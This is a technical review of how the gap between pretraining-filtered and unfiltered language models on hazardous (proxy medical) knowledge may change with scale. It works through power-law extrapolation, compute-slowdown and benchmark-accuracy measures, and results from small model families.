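# Extrapolating the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models to frontier compute

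## Filtered and unfiltered models, and why small ones are used to predict large ones

Pretraining data filtering removes text on chosen subjects from a language model's training data so that the model knows little about them. Its advocates mainly want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. To measure a filter's effect, researchers train one model on the filtered text and another on the full text, then compare what the two know. Nearly all published comparisons use models far smaller than the ones companies deploy. The large models are the ones that matter for safety, so anyone judging filtering as a safeguard has to use the difference between two small models to estimate the difference between two very large ones.

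### What a filter removes

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer collects a corpus of text, which may run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to each next token in the text. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions or refuse requests, but it erases little of what the model learned in pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model. This difficulty has led to interest in keeping text that teaches unwanted knowledge out of the corpus.

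The simplest filters work on whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for biology. They had a language model extract a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject, then searched the corpus for those terms. The search took very little compute and passed the 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of the terms. For pretraining, the team removed the other 8.42%, harmless biology included, without first checking it with a small classifier, a model that estimates how likely a document is to belong to the unwanted subject. They used the classifier only in the weaker of their two filters, during a shorter training phase at the end.

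Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier labels every token, and they tried two ways of handling the ones it flags. Masking keeps the token as context but drops it from the training objective, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also drops it from the objective, but replaces it with a blank marker. Both methods are precise enough to filter a remark on salmonella out of a web page about hydroponic farming and keep everything else.

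Both kinds of filter make mistakes. Leakage is text from the hazard domain (the subject the developer wants to remove) that the filter misses and the model still trains on. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels were themselves noisy. Even a small amount of leaked text may be enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English documents that contained occasional French sentences. Researchers could still get some basic French from it. A developer can reduce leakage by setting the classifier to remove more text, but this also removes more harmless text.

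Leakage also grows with the corpus, so a model trained on more data has more hazard text to learn from even if the filter is equally accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that hazard text makes up 1% of a corpus and that the filter misses a tenth of it. A model that trains on 36 billion tokens then receives 36 million tokens of hazard text, while one that trains on 10 trillion receives 10 billion.

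### The paired comparison

To measure a filter's effect, researchers train a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same architecture on the same number of tokens, so the corpus is the only planned difference between them. The match is slightly imperfect because filtering shortens the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues had to run their filtered models a little past one full pass through the filtered corpus to reach the 550 billion tokens of the unfiltered baseline, so those models saw some documents twice. This repetition is unlikely to matter much when the filter removes 8% of documents, but it could matter when the filter removes half.

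Researchers then test both models in the hazard domain, where the filtered one should do worse, and in the retain domain, which covers the subjects where it should do just as well. The retain domain is an essential control because a filter that lowers performance everywhere has just produced a worse model. Repeating the comparison at several sizes gives paired families, which are two series of models of increasing size that differ only in whether their training corpus was filtered. Researchers need these families to see whether the gap changes with scale, since a single pair measures it at only one size.

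### Loss, compute and the power law

The most direct measure of what a model has learned about a subject is its loss on text from that subject. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. The model must not have trained on the test text. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, used PubMed articles for the hazard domain. For the retain domain, they used biology papers from bioRxiv and non-medical papers from arXiv and PhilPapers.

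Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A good approximation for ordinary language models is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion parameters. They describe 4.8 billion tokens as four times the compute-optimal amount for a model of 61 million parameters, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. If the largest model had the same ratio, it trained on 36 billion tokens, and its compute was 6 × 1.8 billion × 36 billion, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

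As compute rises, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, which researchers usually describe with a power law:

loss = E + R × (C / C₀)^(−α)

Here C is compute and C₀ is a reference amount of compute. E is the loss floor, which a family of models approaches but does not go below as compute increases. R is the loss above that floor at C₀, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast this excess loss shrinks with more compute.

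In an invented example, the floor is 2, R is 1 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the exponent is 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79. Loss falls from 3.00 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.79 at 10²¹, 2.63 at 10²², and 2.25 at 10²⁶.

Suppose a researcher has only the first two of these points and assumes there is no floor. A straight line through them on logarithmic axes gives 2.60 at 10²², close enough to the true 2.63 that the difference could easily be noise. At 10²⁶ the same line gives 1.96, which is impossible because it is below the floor. A curve can therefore fit small models very well even though their results barely constrain its value at much larger compute. Comparing filtered and unfiltered families involves two such curves, each with its own exponent and perhaps its own floor.

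### WMDP and the chance level

It is hard for a policymaker to judge danger from a model's loss on biology papers, so researchers also use benchmarks. The usual one in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry written by subject experts. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information so that the benchmark can be public. One biology question, for instance, is about the difficulty of building a genetic system for large viruses such as SARS-CoV-2. The current version has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

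Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing and guesses would score about 25%. This is the chance level, and a score of 25% means no measurable knowledge. By luck, a guesser's score would vary, but it would usually fall within about 2.4 percentage points of 25% on 1,273 questions and within about 4.2 on 408. By comparison, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four recent open models with scores between 78% and 86% on the biology part and between 65% and 77% on the chemistry part.

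A high score is evidence of knowledge but little else. The model does not have to write anything, because in the protocol of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) the software compares the probabilities it gives to the four options. The report cautions that differences in score do not directly establish differences in a model's practical usefulness for chemical misuse, which would require combining facts over many steps.

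A more basic difficulty is that small models score near chance with or without a filter. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical exam questions, and even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Their 1.8-billion-parameter models also did poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so they switched to a corpus of educational pages. They chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to display real dangerous capabilities. Medicine serves as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one because small models can learn it measurably. The substitution is sensible, but any projection from their results must extrapolate from one subject to another as well as from small models to large ones.

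### Six orders of magnitude

Cost is the main reason to work with small models. A paired comparison at the frontier would require a developer to pay for a second full-size training run just to learn what the filter did. Casper and colleagues add that a faulty filter may be discovered only at the end of a long run, and the developer may then have to train again from scratch. A forecast from cheap models would therefore be very valuable. Developers already routinely use small models to choose training data, although *The Magic Correlations* (2026) questions this practice because some effects of filtering for educational quality differed between models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters.

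The forecast must extend from the largest published filtered family to frontier models. That family ends at the 1.8-billion-parameter model above, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Frontier training compute can only be estimated, since companies seldom disclose it. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

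Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a higher estimate of almost 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) credits the same figure to The New York Times of 15 October 2026. An informal forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model its author thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that figure is closer to a guess.

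| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Internazionale |
| Largest model in the largest filtered family | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 billion parameters, assuming 20 tokens for each |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10²¹ | Internazionale |
| Filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Internazionale |
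| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10²⁷ | Internazionale |

On these figures, frontier models use between 1.2 million and 2.5 million times as much training compute as the largest model in the filtered family, a gap of a little over six orders of magnitude. That largest model falls between GPT-1 and GPT-2 in compute. With a gap this large, the choice between the Grok 4 and Astra estimates hardly matters, nor does the possibility that the totals include training after pretraining, which a pretraining filter does not cover. The narrow range of the data matters more, because the family's models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, span less than three orders of magnitude in compute. The projection therefore has to extend at least twice as far as the data do. The model of O'Brien and colleagues is almost two orders of magnitude nearer the frontier, but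 they trained filtered and unfiltered models only at that size, so their results do not show a trend with scale. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which adds an order of magnitude roughly every 17 months.

Over that distance, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could widen, stay the same, or narrow. It would widen if the filtered models had a smaller scaling exponent in the hazard domain, because each tenfold increase in compute would then help the unfiltered models more. Rathi and Radford interpret their own model family this way. In that family, the compute slowdown (how many times more compute a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to reach the same hazard-domain loss) rose with model size. The gap would stay the same if filtering wasted the same share of compute at every scale.

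The gap could also close at larger scales. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that sufficiently large models will pick up dangerous capabilities from the few samples that slip past the filter. The effect of filtering would then grow with model size up to some point and shrink beyond it. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering to keep them from learning the targeted material.

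## Three measures of the gap and how they can disagree

Whether the gap widens, stays the same or narrows depends partly on which of three measures researchers use: the loss difference, the compute slowdown or the accuracy gap. At any one model size, all three usually give the same ranking of two filters by strength. But as compute grows, one measure can rise while another falls, so the same two model families can support both the claim that filtering gets stronger with scale and the claim that it gets weaker.

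The loss difference is the filtered model's hazard-domain loss minus the unfiltered model's at equal compute. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by the unfiltered model's at equal hazard-domain loss. The accuracy gap is the unfiltered model's accuracy on a hazard benchmark minus the filtered model's, in percentage points, at equal compute.

On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, the loss difference is the vertical distance between the two curves and the slowdown is the horizontal distance. On the invented curve used earlier, the unfiltered family has a loss of 2.79 at 10²¹ FLOP and 2.63 at 10²². If a filtered model trained with 10²² FLOP has a loss of 2.79, the loss difference is 0.16 and the slowdown is 10.

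The slowdown has no units, which makes it easier to compare across studies than loss per token. Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits text, so a difference of 0.16 in one study may not mean the same as 0.16 in another. But the slowdown depends on the shape of the unfiltered family's loss curve as well as on the filter. Where that curve is nearly flat, a tiny loss difference becomes a large slowdown.

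### Two power laws with no floor

To see how the measures move, write one power law for each family:

L_u(C) = E_u + A_u × C^(−a_u)

L_f(C) = E_f + A_f × C^(−a_f)

The subscripts u and f stand for unfiltered and filtered. E is again the loss floor and a is the scaling exponent, while the constant A replaces the earlier R and C₀. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives the more common version, which has a constant floor and separate terms for parameters and training tokens. A law in compute alone is a reasonable simplification if both families divide their compute between parameters and tokens by the same rule.

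Suppose first that both floors are zero. A filtered model trained with compute C has loss A_f × C^(−a_f). Let M be the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss:

A_u × M^(−a_u) = A_f × C^(−a_f)

M = (A_u/A_f)^(1/a_u) × C^(a_f/a_u)

The slowdown S is C divided by M:

S = (A_f/A_u)^(1/a_u) × C^(1 − a_f/a_u)

The power of C determines how the slowdown changes with compute. If the two exponents are equal, that power is zero and the slowdown is the same at every scale. The slowdown grows with compute only if the filtered family's exponent is smaller. If the filtered exponent were larger, the slowdown would shrink and eventually fall below 1, which would mean that the filtered model had learned more about the hazard domain than the unfiltered one. This is implausible, so the formula would have to stop holding before that point.

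The power 1/a_u makes the slowdown very sensitive to loss. With an unfiltered exponent of 0.05, a filtered loss 19% above the unfiltered loss gives a slowdown of 30. With an exponent of 0.15, the filtered loss must be 67% higher to give the same slowdown. At an exponent of 0.05, overstating the filtered loss by just 2% raises the estimated slowdown by almost half.

The loss difference behaves differently. With zero floors it is

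L_f − L_u = A_f × C^(−a_f) − A_u × C^(−a_u)

If the filtered exponent is smaller, this difference grows until the filtered loss is a_u/a_f times the unfiltered loss. It then shrinks towards zero because both losses approach zero, but the slowdown keeps growing.

The table below shows an invented case. Both families start with a loss of 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The exponent is 0.15 for the unfiltered family and 0.12 for the filtered family.

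| Compute (FLOP) | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Loss difference | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 16 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 40 |

The loss difference peaks at 0.33 near 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and falls by more than two-fifths by 10²⁶ FLOP, while the slowdown rises from 1 to 40 over the whole range. Researchers would report that the filter was weakening at large scale if they plotted only the loss difference, but that it was strengthening if they plotted the slowdown. A loss of 0.25 is impossible on real text, but if both families have the same positive floor, the first two loss columns can be read as the loss above that floor, and the last two columns are unchanged.

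### A higher floor for the filtered family

The families may not share a floor. If the filtered corpus contains no trace of some facts, then no amount of training on it will teach them, and the filtered family's hazard-domain loss may level off above the unfiltered family's. At very large compute the filtered loss is then close to E_f and barely moves. An unfiltered model passes that level at a fixed compute:

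M* = (A_u / (E_f − E_u))^(1/a_u)

From there on, the slowdown is roughly C/M*, so ten times the compute gives ten times the slowdown. Extra compute barely improves the filtered model in the hazard domain, and even an infinitely large filtered model would perform no better there than an unfiltered model trained with M*. This holds whatever the two exponents are.

Suppose both families have an exponent of 0.15 and the same starting excess of 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the filtered family's floor is 0.5 higher. The loss difference is then 0.5 at every scale. The slowdown is 4.4 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 15 at 10²², 99 at 10²⁴ and about 1,450 at 10²⁶, and M* is about 10²⁴ FLOP. A straight line on logarithmic axes through only the values at 10²⁰ and 10²² would predict a slowdown of about 170 at 10²⁶, too low by a factor of more than eight.

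A rising slowdown at small scale has at least two possible explanations. The filtered family may have a smaller exponent, or it may have the same exponent and a higher floor. The two explanations can produce similar slowdown curves over a short range of compute, but they lead to very different values at frontier compute.

It isn't obvious which explanation fits a real filter. Leakage is a reason to doubt the higher floor. The amount of leaked data grows with the corpus, so a large enough filtered model might eventually learn everything the unfiltered one does. The two families would then share a floor, and any rise in the slowdown would have to come from the smaller exponent.

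### An accuracy gap that rises and falls

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark can't fall much below chance or rise above some ceiling. It tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, so the accuracy gap can widen and then narrow even if the filter's effect on learning stays constant.

Consider a hypothetical benchmark with four options per question, on which an unfiltered model scores

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (x − 22)))

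where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. A tiny model scores 25%, accuracy climbs fastest around 10²² FLOP, and a huge model levels off at 85%. Now suppose that filtering causes a slowdown of exactly 30 at every scale. The filtered model trained with 10²² FLOP then scores what an unfiltered model scores at 10²² divided by 30, or 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the formula, x drops by 1.48, the logarithm of 30.

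| Compute (FLOP) | Unfiltered accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 27.8% | 25.3% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 10²² | 55.0% | 30.9% | 24.1 | 30 |
| 10²⁴ | 82.2% | 66.2% | 16.0 | 30 |
| 10²⁶ | 84.9% | 83.7% | 1.2 | 30 |

The filter's effect on learning is the same from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but the gap in benchmark scores makes its strength appear to change. At 10²⁰ FLOP the filter looks weak. The gap is 2.5 points, which would not stand out from noise on a benchmark the size of WMDP's biology part, where two models with equally little knowledge could easily differ by 3 points by chance. The gap peaks at 30 points near 5 × 10²² FLOP, and a researcher working at that scale would call the filter very strong. By 10²⁶ FLOP the filter looks useless.

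The filter's low score at 10²⁶ FLOP is partly due to the difficulty of the benchmark. If the questions were harder, so that accuracy climbed fastest around 10²⁵ FLOP, the same filter with the same slowdown would show a gap of 29 points at 10²⁶ and no measurable gap at 10²⁰. Still, the small gap on the easier questions is real, because both models can answer them. If those questions cover what a weapon-maker needs to know, the filter no longer keeps that knowledge out of the model. A constant 30-fold slowdown only delays the knowledge, by about two years at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier compute.

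The accuracy gap can shrink even as the slowdown grows. If the slowdown starts at 30 at 10²⁰ FLOP and rises as C^0.2, it reaches about 475 at 10²⁶. The gap on the original benchmark is then 2.5 points at 10²⁰, 27 at 10²², 33 at 10²⁴ and 7 at 10²⁶.

The example also assumes that two models with the same hazard-domain loss score the same on the benchmark, whichever corpus they trained on. This is probably only roughly true. Rathi and Radford point out that measuring success by loss unfairly favors masking. Loss on medical text measures exactly the prediction that masking leaves untrained, and a model that still receives the masked tokens as context might have learned more than its loss suggests. For this reason, they tested their largest models on exam questions and free-form answers.

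Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that loss also doesn't measure how the correct token ranks against the alternatives. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30%, that token ranks first when the best alternative has 25% but not when it has 35%, yet its contribution to the loss is the same in both cases. They propose instead tracking how often the correct token is among the model's top predictions.

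Average loss also doesn't show which tokens the loss comes from. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that confines knowledge of an unwanted subject to a small set of parameters and sets them to zero after training. This can make the model assign extremely low probability to relevant words, which gives a very high loss without necessarily removing much knowledge. In experiments on bilingual children's stories, the researchers corrected for this by fitting a simple adjustment to the model's output before measuring loss. In a later experiment on biology text, they looked at individual tokens and found that the loss had risen broadly, so a few extreme tokens did not explain the average. Similar checks on filtered models would make a large loss difference easier to trust.

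### Matching losses in trained models

The formulas above require both curves, but in practice researchers have a handful of trained models and have to estimate the slowdown from them. Rathi and Radford (Appendix B.1) train a filtered model with a known amount of compute and measure its loss on medical text. They plot the unfiltered models' losses against compute on logarithmic axes, join neighbouring points with straight lines, and find the compute at which this line reaches the filtered model's loss.

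A straight line on these axes is a power law with no floor, the form used in the appendix (loss proportional to compute raised to −α). Omitting the floor hardly matters between two unfiltered models of similar size, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. It matters more when the filtered model's loss is higher than that of the smallest unfiltered model, because the matching point then lies beyond the end of the measured curve.

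The largest reported slowdown, about 7,000-fold for the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, may depend on extrapolation. If that model trained with 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an unfiltered model would match it at about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, the 61-million-parameter model at the bottom of the reported range needs about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, eight times as much. The match therefore depends on either extrapolating below that model or interpolating between it and a smaller one. The table of architectures does include a 13-million-parameter model, which would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

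If the line was extended, leaving out the floor probably made the slowdown too large. A power law with a floor is steeper at low compute than a straight line through later points, so the true curve reaches a high loss sooner as compute decreases. On the invented curve with a floor of 2, the loss reaches 4.0 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but a line through the points at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP reaches it at about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, which makes the slowdown nearly three times too high. Even after correcting an error of that size, the slowdown would still be in the thousands, but the error could distort the trend because it affects the largest slowdowns most.

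The slowdowns that Rathi and Radford plot and quote are the filtered model's compute divided by the unfiltered (baseline) model's, which is the definition used here. But the appendix defines "relative compute slowdown" as the inverse, baseline compute divided by filtered compute. This gives 1/7,000, or 0.00014, for the case above, and the number falls as filtering gets more effective. Anyone who fits a trend to their numbers should check which ratio is being used, because the sign of the exponent depends on it.

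The same matching can be done in the retain domain, where it measures how much the intervention slows learning. Shilov and colleagues found that their method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6% in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, so a developer would need 6% more compute to reach the retain-domain loss of ordinary training. They also plot biology loss against retain-domain loss, with lines marking equal compute. This plot is a useful addition to the three measures because a method that makes a model worse at everything does not look effective when models are compared at equal retain-domain loss.

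### Relative scaling laws

Rathi and Radford call their plot of slowdown against model size a relative scaling law. The term comes from Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, who wanted to know whether added compute helps language models more with some kinds of text than with others. They divide the loss in one condition, the treatment, by the loss in another, the baseline, at equal compute. If each loss follows a power law with no floor, the ratio does too:

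G = γ × F^Δβ

F is compute, γ is the treatment's constant A divided by the baseline's, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the treatment's. The gap widens when Δβ is positive, because the treatment improves more slowly, and narrows when Δβ is negative.

For a filter, the filtered family is the treatment and Δβ is a_u − a_f. The link to the slowdown is simple when both floors are zero:

S = G^(1/a_u)

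The two quantities therefore always move in the same direction, but by very different amounts. With exponents of 0.05 for unfiltered models and 0.04 for filtered ones, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the loss ratio by 1.15 and the slowdown by 16. If the filtered exponent were 0.035, the slowdown would grow 63-fold. An error of 0.005 in one exponent, which would be hard to detect in a few small models, changes the projected growth by a factor of four.

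Held and colleagues argue for using a ratio when the loss difference is shrinking, because a small difference in loss between large models can go with a large difference in what the models can do. A shrinking loss difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are becoming equally capable. They add that researchers understand this link poorly, and that it's unclear whether further reductions still bring large gains on most tasks once loss is low. The argument favours a ratio or a slowdown over a raw difference, but it doesn't show that a growing slowdown means a growing difference in dangerous ability.

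Ignoring a loss floor can also distort an extrapolation of the ratio. If both families in the first table have a floor of 1.5, the filtered loss is 8% above the unfiltered loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, 13% above it at 10²⁴ and 11% above it at 10²⁶. The ratio then keeps falling towards 1. A researcher who fitted the law without a floor to the points at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ would predict 38% at 10²⁶. Held and colleagues, who trained their own models in that same range, describe relative laws as empirical diagnostics. They warn that estimates of Δβ may be unstable if losses depart from a straight line on logarithmic axes, the range of scales is too short, or something other than scale adds much variation.

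They also interpret a slope only if its sign is statistically significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test, in which the researcher refits the law to many random resamples of the data and sees how often the slope changes sign. The matching procedure in Rathi and Radford's appendix gives one slowdown for each model size, with no uncertainty interval. An interval would be useful because a small change in measured loss produces a large change in slowdown.

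To try out the method, Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, and found that some gaps narrowed with more compute and others widened. For one corpus, loss on a broad benchmark of academic subjects was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the difference was under 5% at 10²⁰ FLOP. Among regional varieties of written English, the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian text, hardly changed for Singaporean text, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan text.

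Regional varieties of English from countries with more English speakers online had better slopes, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.84. This suggests that scarce text has a smaller exponent. If so, a filter that makes hazard text scarce should produce a slowdown that grows. But the results on academic subjects suggest the opposite, since legal and philosophical text is also scarce in the two web corpora and the humanities still caught up. Neither comparison involves a filter, and each tests a single model on different kinds of text, so some of the difference may come from the text itself.

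An appendix to the paper is closer to the filtering case because it varies the training method and keeps the test text the same. It compares optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. One called Muon had a clear advantage over the others in small models, but the advantage seemed to shrink with scale, which a single small comparison would miss.

Held and colleagues also found that how a developer splits compute between model size and training tokens can matter as much as the total. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of tokens fixed, the gaps between varieties of English shifted much as they had when both grew together. But when they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more and more tokens, every variety improved and the gaps stayed almost the same. If filtered and unfiltered families behave the same way, the slowdown would depend more on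 model size than on compute, and a trend measured at 20 tokens per parameter would not carry over to a frontier model trained at a much higher ratio.

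## How the gap changed with size in small model families

Two research groups have filtered medical text out of the same web corpus, trained models of increasing size on the rest, and reported different trends. Rathi and Radford found that the gap widened with size under every filter they tried. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that it stayed level under a document filter and widened under a token filter. A third group removed other subjects and found that the gap widened with size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measured the gap differently and one of them changed its filter partway through its series of models.

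### Medicine in models up to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61, 113, 224, 521, 1,030 and 1,816 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, which consists of web pages chosen for educational value. They compared an unfiltered series with three filtered series, one each for document filtering, token masking and token removal. They counted text as medical if it could be useful in a clinic, which covers symptoms, treatments, virology and medical genetics. They kept text on psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They set each classifier to the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of medical text the classifier catches with the share of its detections that are correct.

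At the largest size, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000-fold. Token filtering had more effect than document filtering at every size. Rathi and Radford plot the slowdowns of the smaller models but don't list the values, though the endpoints limit the possible trend somewhat.

Compute rises with the square of model size in this family because training tokens increase in proportion to parameters, so the largest model took about 886 times as much compute as the smallest. With a slowdown of 30, the largest document-filtered model matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. That size is well inside the measured range, so the figure doesn't depend on extrapolation. If the smallest document-filtered model was no better at medicine than the unfiltered model of the same size, its slowdown was at least 1, and the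 slowdown grew on average no faster than the square root of compute.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain because it relies on a match to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, smaller than any in the series. If it is roughly right, token removal already had a strong effect in small models. Medical loss fell as the removal models grew, so the smallest of them can have matched an unfiltered model of at most about 22 million parameters, and its slowdown would have been at least 8.

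Token filters do so much better because medical text is spread thinly across the corpus. Only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, and about 37% are more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flags 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those are not medical. A document filter thus removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in the documents that pass. In models of 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens filtered between 3% and 50%. For any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones.

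The filters differed much less on exam questions than on loss. After further training to answer questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models all scored near chance on the medical exam benchmarks MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, although the token-filtered ones were somewhat weaker on MedQA-USMLE. A 30-fold slowdown already brought scores close to chance, so a 7,000-fold slowdown could hardly lower them further. Scores on other subjects barely changed, apart from a slight drop in biology under token filtering.

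Written answers showed a clearer difference between the filters. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judge answers to common health questions. Token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model according to the main text, or as little as a twentieth as often according to a figure caption. Document filtering reduced accuracy less. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while the model trained with masked tokens named bullying, peer pressure and social media. These tests cover only the largest models, so they can't show whether the gap grew with size.

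### How filter quality changes the trend

The 11% of tokens on which the best classifier disagreed with its reference labels turn out to matter a lot. Rathi and Radford made the classifier worse on purpose by flipping a random share r of its labels, and trained a new series of models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. The error rate then becomes

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

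so flipping one label in ten raises it from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate. The first few extra errors did most of the damage, and further ones mattered less once the filter was already poor. A developer whose classifier is slightly worse should therefore expect a much smaller slowdown. Random flips are an imperfect imitation of real errors, though. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole passages on topics it handles badly, and a model can probably learn more from an intact passage than from scattered tokens.

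Filter quality can affect how fast the gap grows as well as how large it is. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on coarser labels, where each token inherited the label of its sentence or document. Filtering with these was only slightly less effective overall, but it scaled worse. A mediocre filter can therefore look almost as good as a better one in small models but fall behind as models grow. Rathi and Radford also compared classifiers of different accuracy, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and the more accurate ones were generally more effective filters. Since each removed the same amount of text, the difference must have come from which tokens they flagged.

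A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by removing more text. In another set of models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford masked increasing shares of the corpus. The more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, but given enough scale, they came closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. Rathi and Radford attribute this to an aggressive filter removing nearly all of the medical text but only most of the harmless text, so that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left.

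This explanation depends on larger models needing less text to learn a subject, but that would also help them learn from any medical text the filter misses. Models of 521 million parameters are too small to show which effect would be stronger as models grow.

### Medical answers in a second family

Glarou and Jaggi mainly tested a way of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, but they also trained document-filtered and token-filtered families for comparison. They trained models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The document filter removed the documents it rated most medical until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. On test documents, it removed 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. The token filter replaced 15% of tokens with a blank marker in the three smaller models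 and 20% in the largest.

The main measure of medical knowledge is task loss, the negative log-probability a model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens and then over four sets of medical questions. Task loss can reveal differences between models that are too small to score above chance on multiple choice. The table shows how much each filter raised task loss, and how many tokens of medical articles the filtered models then needed to match the unfiltered model on that kind of text.

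| Parameters | Added task loss, document filter | Added task loss, token filter | Tokens to catch up, document filter | Tokens to catch up, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 (stronger filter) | 100,000 | 230,000 (stronger filter) |

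Under the document filter, the added task loss shows no clear trend with model size. An added loss of 1.39 means that the filtered model gives a typical token of the correct answer about 25% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it, and 1.27 means about 28%. A straight line fitted to the four values falls by 0.02 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to +0.13. This interval is consistent with no trend, but also with growth of 0.4 over the whole range, nearly a third of the average added loss.

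The token filter's added loss rises with each increase in model size, but two-thirds of the rise comes at the last increase, where Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened the filter. Over the first three sizes, the added loss rose by about 0.10 per doubling. At that rate, it would have reached about 2.7 at the largest size instead of 3.04. The stronger filter also did more damage outside medicine, since the added loss on biology questions rose from 0.72 to 1.01 between the last two sizes. The added loss probably does grow with model size, but the evidence is weak because only three models used the same filter settings.

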